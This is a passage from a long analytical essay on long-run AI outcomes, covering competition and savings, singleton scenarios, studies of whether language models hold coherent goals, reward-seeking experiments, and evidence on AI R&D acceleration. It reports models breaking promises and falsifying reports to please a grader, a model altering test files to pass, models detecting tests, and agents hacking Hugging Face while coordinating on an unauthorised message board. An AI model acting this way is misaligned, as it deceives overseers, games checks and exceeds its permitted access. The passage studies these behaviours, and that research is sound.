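A society that kept spending half its income on its own people would end up with a tiny share of the economy. Christiano replies that keeping people safe and maintaining today's quality of life would take much less than that, and the cost need not rise with income. If a community spends a fixed sum each year, starting at 5% of its income, while its rivals save everything, its wealth relative to theirs never falls below 95% of the starting level, because the sum becomes a smaller share of its income as it grows richer. Even if the sum started at half its income, the community would keep at least half its relative position. Competition is therefore much harder on people whose spending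 grows with their wealth than on people whose spending levels off once they are comfortable.

### Patience across space

Shulman argued in 2012 that preserving values could require little sacrifice, even over cosmic distances. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an empty universe at the same time. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other only wants to expand. The first can send out self-copying probes just as quickly as the second, and wait to use the resources for happy lives until the probes have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

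The extra burden is a set of instructions about what to do at the end. Each probe already carries a vast store of technical data, so Shulman suggested that the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the patient civilisation's probes would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the rival's, which would matter far less than random obstacles.

The race has to end, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a few billion light-years are within reach. If space had no limit, even this tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. Computers can also compare copies and correct errors, which makes it much easier to keep the probes' instructions intact than to prevent mutations in living things. Hanson agreed that the strategy could work, but said it would require a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that building self-control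 into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

The strategy also requires secure property, because the patient civilisation gains nothing by waiting if an attacker can take its galaxies as soon as it stops investing in weapons. Assadi therefore treats this kind of patience as useful only if defence eventually becomes much easier than attack.

Critch accepted that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but did not accept that the early advantage of ignoring human values is small. Once companies that cared only about power had pulled ahead, people who wanted more influence might find it easiest to invest in those companies or copy them, so even those people's savings would strengthen the companies.

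The savings formula can be used to estimate how large this early advantage would have to be. Suppose that companies that keep people involved in decisions grow at 80% of the average rate. After 10,000-fold growth, they keep 16% of their original share. If they catch up in efficiency once the economy has grown tenfold, they keep 63%. A serious handicap can therefore do limited damage if it ends early. Critch's argument is strongest if the handicap persists, or if a brief lead is enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

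### War and confiscation

These calculations assume that everyone keeps what they save. Christiano pointed out that governments already tax high savers and transfer far more to low savers than low savers would lose from a small difference in savings rates. Capital could move to countries with lower taxes, but he expected that to happen slowly and to matter much less than losses from war. If competition did destroy human values, he thought the more likely causes were a race to claim space without secure property rights, or a war between blocs that saved at different rates.

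Small risks of this kind add up quickly. At 3% growth a year, an economy takes about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold. A community with a 1% chance each year of losing everything would have about a 4% chance of having anything left by then. By comparison, saving 95% instead of 99% would leave it with 69% of its share.

Much faster growth would leave less time for such losses. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing hardware with improvements in algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. If the economy ever grew at that pace, it would be 10,000 times larger in four years, and a community with the same annual risk would have a 96% chance of keeping its property over that time. But the annual risk might rise, because a country that saw its rival pulling away so quickly could decide to attack before it lost the chance.

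### Would several powers stay several?

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. History offers some support, since political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and alliances that span continents. Assadi counters that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A singleton could also form without conquest. Bostrom allows that one could arise if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values. A bargain among many powers might also create one if it took the form of a treaty that no member could break.

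A single country might also come to dominate by growing. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why AGI might end this balance. An economy that can turn its output into more workers, in the form of AIs and robots, may grow faster as it gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with the curve

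Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's initial output, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose two countries start with 60 and 40 units of output and k is 1/6,000, so the larger one initially grows by about 1% a year. Its share of their combined output rises as follows:

| Years | Larger country's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 90 | 86% |
| 99 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 100, so a real economy would have to stop following it before then. Most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth this much.

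Trade makes dominance harder, because smaller countries that trade freely can grow as one large economy. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and Forethought notes that the United States and its allies together already produce that much. Copying is a bigger obstacle, because rivals can learn from products they buy. The leader's own AI companies would also want to sell their services to foreign factories, and blocking those sales would take a large government effort and make the leader poorer for a time.

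A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects copying to become much harder once AIs do the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and no human spies could work among the AIs. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a large enough head start could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. That condition would be hard to meet, because other countries would have a strong reason to attack and embargo a country on course to dominate the world.

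Members of a coalition might also hold back for fear of being excluded later. If 100 people each control 1% of the economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of those 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule against such blocs. Forethought doubts that this fear would restrain a single country, whose government can stop its regions from breaking away, or a bloc united by ideology.

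A technological lead would normally be temporary, because the leader would eventually run out of things to invent and the others would catch up. But the leader could gain a permanent advantage by claiming resources in space. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's energy, it would keep that share even after its rivals had equally good technology. The rivals might still hold the remaining 10% securely if defence were strong enough. The world would then indefinitely have one giant power and several small ones, without becoming a singleton.

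## Do current AI systems pursue single, coherent goals?

Arguments about long-term AI outcomes usually assume that AIs or their owners have lasting goals, which a single winner could lock in or competition could erode. Coherence theorems do not show that capable AIs must have such goals, so researchers have begun to look for them in existing language models.

If an AI's underlying goal were to control as much computing power as possible, it should prefer more computing power whether someone asks in English or in French, and whether the question comes on its own or in the middle of a programming job. It should also take extra computing power across different tasks, such as translating a book and keeping a shop's accounts. Its mistakes should leave it with too much computing power more often than too little.

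No single sign of consistency proves that a system pursues a coherent goal. A calculator with a faulty circuit may always err in the same direction, but it has no goal. An AI could also give consistent answers about its preferences but not act on them.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The best-known evidence for coherence comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes. They drew the pairs from a list of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the two options because models sometimes favour an option because of its position.

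They then looked for the utilities that best explained each model's choices. Every outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2.

Suppose a holiday, a bicycle and a kayak have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the AI will choose the holiday over the bicycle 84% of the time, the bicycle over the kayak also 84%, and the holiday over the kayak 98%. If the AI made the first two choices as predicted but usually chose the kayak over the holiday, no utilities could fit all three results. A good fit across hundreds of outcomes is therefore evidence of a consistent ranking.

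The fit improved as models became larger. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle of the kind a money pump exploits. The value that larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is well above chance but still leaves many choices that the fitted utilities did not predict.

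Some of the preferences are worrying. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, which resembles the goal preservation that the classic argument predicts. This aversion was a stated preference, and the experiment did not show models resisting actual changes to their preferences.

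The results on power fit the classic argument less well. Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give them power without coercion, but this preference did not increase with scale, and larger models were more averse to coercive power. An AI that valued power only as a means to something else would have no obvious reason to care how it gained that power.

The models' time preferences also complicate the idea of a single maximiser. Mazeika and colleagues asked them to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. As models grew, a hyperbolic curve fit their answers more closely and an exponential curve less closely. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign that larger models care about the long term, but hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent abandon its own plans.

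For example, suppose an AI values a sum t years away at its face value divided by 1 + t. Then $1,500 next year is worth $750 to it today, so it takes $1,000 now instead. If it must choose between $1,000 in five years and $1,500 in six, the values are about $167 and $214, so it plans to wait for the $1,500. Five years later, the same formula would make it change its mind and take the $1,000. People often discount the future this way too.

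### One ranking or many?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether these preferences depend on how the questions are worded. Using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing and the option labels, and placed questions in the middle of programming work. The fitted utilities stayed very similar, so the preferences don't seem to depend on superficial wording.

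The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model always picks A when it is indifferent but has to choose, and they count such cases as 50–50. Utilities fitted this way predicted other choices better. The explanation is convincing for near ties like this one, but averaging the two orders would also hide a preference that did depend on the order.

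Changing a model's role affects its preferences much more than changing the wording does. Mazeika and colleagues compared AI preferences with those of politicians by telling a model, in one opening sentence, to answer as a particular person. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. So the consistent preferences may belong to the character a model is playing, and the same network can play many characters.

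The AIs with context-dependent preferences that Perrier considers would behave similarly, though Perrier offers this "preference superposition" as a hypothesis, not a measurement. One could still describe these preferences with a single ranking by making the context part of every outcome, but that ranking would predict as little as Shah's utility function for the twitching robot.

Training can also produce different characters from the same starting point. In a toy project, a small language model chose its own rewards during training (Zhong, 2026, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*). All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompt order, but the resulting characters ranged from a Party loyalist to a lover of the universe. Most were fairly self-consistent. This fits Drexler's view that an AI's goals depend on how people build it, although results from such a small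 model are weak evidence about the leading systems.

### Bias and variance in AI errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach the question through mistakes. They ask whether AIs fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They gave models the same tasks many times and split the average error into two parts:

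error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. Suppose that several AIs should each order 10 boxes of paper, and that each AI has two equally likely results:

| Possible orders | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
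| 13 or 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 12 or 14 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 or 11 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |

The AI that orders 13 boxes every time could have a hidden preference for extra paper, or it could have misread the stock list. Bias does not distinguish between a wrong goal and a repeated mistake. Higher incoherence in this study also need not mean more random behaviour. In the last two rows, the AI that orders 10 or 11 boxes is more accurate and less erratic than the one that orders 12 or 14, but its incoherence is five times as high because its bias is proportionally even lower than its variance.

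Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI risk. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each. The models were more incoherent when they reasoned at greater length or took more actions.

Harder problems take longer, so difficulty might explain the result. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each problem into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate.

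The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

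From this, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That is a reasonable forecast for tasks like those they tested, which had clear correct answers and, in their view, well-specified objectives. They warn that the picture could change if developers reward the wrong thing. In that case

bias = bias from failing to learn the training objective + bias from a wrong training objective.

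Greater capability could shrink the first term and the variance, but would leave the second term in place. If a company rewarded its purchasing AI for ordering 13 boxes when it needed 10, a perfect learner would order 13 every time. Its squared error would be 9 and its incoherence zero. Christiano's worry about easily measured goals concerns this second term.

The method also works less well when there is no correct answer. For open-ended questions about AI risk, the researchers measured how much the text of the answers varied. Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time it was asked a question about being disconnected. But varied text can express the same position, and an AI that wanted to avoid disconnection might try a different argument each time.

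*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* conflict less than they seem to. *Utility Engineering* averages many answers and finds that the averages form a consistent ranking, while *The Hot Mess of AI* measures how much individual attempts vary around their average. A model could have a stable ranking on average and still act erratically on a long task.

Averaging can also reduce scatter. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging ten answers would therefore cut variance by 90%. An agent cannot use averaging to undo an action such as deleting a file, but it could compare several plans before it acts.

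### Learning to please the grader

Training might give an AI an aim more general than any of its tasks. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model that inferred what the grader rewards and then did it could score well on almost any task. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing models' beliefs about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed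 the two preferences. If each copy does what the grader rewards according to its documents, the model is putting the grader's preferences above its developers'.

Both preferences have to be in the documents. In an earlier version, Højmark and colleagues described only one authority's wishes, and models often inferred that the other authorities wanted the same thing.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish a programming task. It broke the promise at these rates:

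| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Switching the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

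Over the training run, the model also increasingly made neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, according to the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. The model had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to everything it read.

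Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass programming tests by altering the test files. On one style choice, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose less, from 2 points to 15.

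These are the strongest signs so far that training can instil a broad aim, but the evidence has large limitations. The trend over time comes from a single training run, and the tests were mostly short programming tasks. On two of the four main programming tests, the rise was smaller and the evidence mixed. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, since a model might think about graders when programming but not when chatting. Their method cannot show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

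Reward-seeking also differs from the goal in the paperclip story. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise when its documents stated that the grader rewarded honesty. It followed one strategy, but the results depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. As Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *The behavioral selection model*, an AI can have such motivations without a coherent long-term goal.

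*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* suggests that a reward-seeking AI may be easier to control if it cares only about the current episode, meaning one training task from the first action to the final score. Such an AI would have to take over before the episode ended or get help from copies working on other episodes, and it would have no reason to hide its motives to protect its reward in later episodes. An AI that wanted reward beyond the episode would be closer to the classic maximiser. The experiments with o3 don't show which kind o3 was.

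### Does varied training favour one strategy?

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. To see why this could happen, suppose an AI system makes 100,000 attempts during training. In 0.1% of them, it reasons about what the grader will reward, which helps in every environment. In 5%, it uses a trick that works only in the current environment, and each environment has its own trick.

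With a single environment, training can reinforce the local trick 5,000 times and the general strategy of reasoning about the grader only 100 times. With 1,000 environments, it still reinforces the general strategy 100 times, but each local trick only five times. At 50 environments, it reinforces the general strategy and each local trick equally often. If reasoning about the grader were ten times rarer at the start, this would take 500 environments. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off, in which enough variety can make up for a rare starting point.

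A strategy can work in other environments without being reward-seeking, though. A commenter on the post noted that arithmetic is useful in many environments too. Varied training may simply favour general skills, and a model that understood its tasks well might gain little from thinking about the grader.

It also matters how common each behaviour is before reinforcement learning begins. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. If a behaviour appears in a share π of attempts and has an advantage g under the reward, its log-odds grow at a rate proportional to

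g × π × (1 − π).

If two behaviours have equal advantages, one that starts at 20% prevalence initially gains log-odds about 16 times as fast as one that starts at 1%. A common local habit could therefore become established before a rare general strategy spreads. In the report, this equation predicted changes during training more accurately than starting prevalence alone did.

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers but only 40% of the wrong ones are long. If training kept only the correct answers, the share of long answers would rise from 50% to 60%, although length did not affect the grading. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

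In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common. They have tested it on several models and training methods. Arguments about whether training favours reward-seeking have been mostly qualitative, and such measurements could help settle them. A developer who knew which pressure was spreading a bad trait could also change that pressure. Without that knowledge, the only option might be to punish the behaviour whenever it appeared.

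Good habits may also generalise. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used a small part of a model's training to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models ...*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and cheating. So even if varied training does favour broad strategies, reward-seeking is only one of them, and developers can influence which one a model learns.

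### Persistent agents at OpenAI

Experiments use artificial situations, so real incidents are useful additional evidence. The most serious incident on which OpenAI has published a technical report began in July 2026 as a routine test of its models' hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that, in an earlier incident, another group of agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board.

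OpenAI describes the July hack as a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the cybersecurity tests. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. On this account, the agents had no lasting goal of their own and were far too persistent in pursuing the one they had been given. The hack still resembles a takeover story in which many agents secretly work together towards a shared end.

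The explanation is plausible. In another post, OpenAI describes a model that can keep trying to reach an objective over a long period, and warns that this persistence can expose security vulnerabilities. An agent that tries many more ways around a barrier is much more likely to find one that works, even if its goal stays the same.

The agents' behaviour after finishing the tests would be better evidence about their goals than the hack itself. Agents that cared only about the tests should have stopped once they had solved them, with no use for access that would help only later, whereas agents with a lasting goal might have kept that access or left instructions for their successors. The resemblance between the two incidents is weaker evidence, because agents with different goals can use the same method.

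Over-persistence still supports part of the classic argument. The agents used access and cooperation as means to an end, as instrumental convergence predicts, and a narrow task was enough to prompt this behaviour. The incidents do not clearly show an aim that outlasts the task, which an AI would need to determine the long-run future according to its own goal.

### Evidence about more capable systems

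These studies are a weak basis for forecasts. Mazeika and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, the largest Qwen3 model in *The Hot Mess of AI* has 32 billion parameters, and the reward-seeking trend comes from o3. Leading systems are now far more capable and have had much more reinforcement learning. Comparing small and large models from one family may not show the effects of that extra training.

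One reason to expect greater coherence within a task is that agents can finish long tasks reliably only if they leave few errors uncorrected. If each of 200 steps had a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, an agent would finish without one only 13% of the time. Agents that regularly complete a day's work must make fewer mistakes than that or correct more of them. Hägele and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because variance can fall in absolute terms while making up a larger share of the remaining errors.

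There is now fairly strong evidence that AI systems act coherently within a task, but only weak evidence that they pursue a single goal across tasks. A system can become very good at completing tasks without having any goals between them. This distinction may matter less as tasks get longer. If an agent's only task is to run a company for ten years, excessive persistence on that task could look much like the single-minded pursuit of a goal.

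Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If 300 runs of a model contain no example of a behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, and people may run a popular model millions of times a day. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one instance might take up an ambitious goal by chance and pass it to others through shared memory. The model's average behaviour over many runs could look incoherent and harmless shortly before this happened.

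A capable AI with a hidden goal would have reason to give misleading answers, and models already recognise some tests of their goals. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Training the model on invented documents instead avoids this problem for now, but the researchers are unsure whether it will keep working on models that can tell when someone has altered their beliefs.

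## What the accounts predict for the coming years, and what has been observed

The accounts also differ on things outsiders can observe without knowing any AI's goals, such as how far ahead the leading developer is and which decisions people still make. In the table, "competing companies" refers to Critch's account, and "gradual loss" covers Christiano's essay and the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

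| | One maximiser | Services | Competing companies | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the most capable AI? | One system ends up far ahead | Many specialised systems share the work | Many companies and countries | Many companies and countries |
| How does failure arrive? | Suddenly, when little seems wrong | Through misuse, accidents or a dangerous agent that someone builds | In plain view, over days or decades | Slowly, perhaps during a boom |
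| Must AIs deceive people? | Yes, until they are too strong to stop | No, though the checks fail if AIs collude | No | No, except in Christiano's Part II |
| Do warnings come first? | Perhaps few that people recognise | Yes, and developers can act on them | Yes, but rivalry stops people acting | Yes, but experts disagree about them |
| What do people still decide? | Most things until the takeover, then nothing | Aims, and the choice between plans | Whatever their rivals leave room for | Less and less |
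| Does AI do more of the work of building AI? (shared) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do people hand over more everyday work? (shared) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two predictions follow from all four accounts, so they cannot be used to distinguish between them. News that AI wrote most of a company's software is consistent with every account. It is useful evidence only when combined with information about who decided what the software should do.

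An observation favours one account over another if it was more likely under the first account. Suppose a close race between developers in 2026 was 60% likely if one system will eventually dominate and 90% likely if none will. Seeing a close race then multiplies the odds that none will dominate by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so someone who began at 50% should move to 60%. Much of the evidence so far shifts the odds by about this little.

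### How close the leaders are

Three companies lead the field, and the gaps between them are small. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 169 points and Google's best scored 166. The leader also changes often. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

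Different companies lead in different subjects. Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed models by a few months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September report in which Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, put the lag at about 4.4 months. Mozilla used METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete half the time. It estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year.

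Mozilla promotes open models, though. Few people have the hardware to run the best of them, and the lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months. An attempt to take over the world would probably depend more on hacking than on average benchmark scores, so the longer lag is more relevant here.

Followers can catch up faster by training on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. They can't do this with a model its developer keeps to itself. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Public rankings could therefore miss a substantial lead. But Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI also has an internal model ahead of its released ones, so having unreleased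 models does not show that one company is far ahead.

A close race is only weak evidence for the three accounts with many powerful systems, because it is also compatible with the classic argument, in which the decisive gap opens after AI starts improving itself quickly. A lead of several years would have been much stronger evidence for the classic argument.

Existing AI abilities should spread further as they get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI job falls at least fourfold each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They expect suppliers of such work to become interchangeable, except where customers need the very best model, as they may in cyber defence. This modestly supports Drexler's picture for ordinary work, but it is weak evidence about conflicts, where being slightly ahead may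 matter a great deal.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain, but the rise is large. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

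AI can lead more of the work without making it go faster. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing researchers to try to measure the effect on speed. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

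The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic may have been late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* also dates an acceleration of about 90% in the best scores to April 2024, when,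 as nostalgebraist notes, AI agents were not yet good enough to explain it.

If Anthropic accelerated by catching up with a method that OpenAI already used, it was a follower closing a gap, which makes a single winner less likely. If AI caused the acceleration, it may be an early stage of the feedback that the classic argument relies on. METR's interviews give some support to AI as the cause, but the timing at OpenAI is a good reason not to attribute all of the acceleration to it.

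### A sudden improvement in prediction

OpenAI has published another kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the scores of its base models, the versions that have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through later stages of training. The test uses OpenAI's own code. For each token, meaning a word or part of one, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The score is

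log-perplexity = −(average of ln p),

so a lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

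OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), the company had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The long pause also makes the later improvement look steeper, since GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier.

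Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written news summary in Swedish, reports that two broader capability indexes do not show the same break. The METR researchers it cites suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and that using them well can raise test results without improving prediction much. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), also warns that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code.

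The 2026 data are therefore only weak evidence that AI is improving itself, but better evidence that progress can be uneven. A company that seems to have stalled may suddenly catch up or move ahead when several years of work produce results at the same time.

### Research tasks in practice

Inside AI companies, agents still fail at much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

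Benchmarks had suggested greater ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, while real work is messier. He finds that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much more slowly than prominent forecasts implied.

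Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the best did well at coding and data analysis but struggled to design informative experiments and interpret the results. METR found a similar limit when it had somewhat older models try to shorten the training time of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. METR roughly estimates that people could have done as well with $2,500 to $3,750 of labour.

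AI is taking over research one type of task at a time, and people still direct much of it, which fits Drexler's account fairly well. But his account also allows for an intelligence explosion, so this pattern is not evidence that progress will stay slow. It is mainly evidence against the idea that research cannot speed up until there is one general agent.

### How a narrow race could produce a decisive lead

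Small gaps between developers are less reassuring if research accelerates. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's prediction test, about 0.06 behind the model OpenAI was using for mathematics. That gap equals more than two and a half years of progress at the old rate of improvement, but less than five months at the new rate.

Faster progress can also widen a lead, as in Millidge's comparison of lead and doubling time. If a follower goes through the same stages as the leader after a fixed delay, then

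gap in progress = leader's head start × speed of research.

The table measures progress in months or years of research at the original speed:

| Speed of research | Gap from a one-month head start | Gap from a four-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 1 month | 4 months |
| 2 times as fast | 2 months | 8 months |
| 12 times as fast | 1 year | 4 years |
| 50 times as fast | Over 4 years | Almost 17 years |

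A one-month head start is unlikely to be decisive even at about twice the original speed, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic. At 50 times the original speed, the leader might develop weapons or defences that the follower could not understand in time. The leader would still need to use them before the follower caught up or completed a defence, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. Copying would also shorten the follower's delay, so a leader that wanted to stay ahead would have reason to keep its best models secret.

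It is unclear whether research can accelerate that much. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than METR's estimate of the company's overall acceleration. One way to reconcile the figures is to suppose that 55% of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest does not speed up at all:

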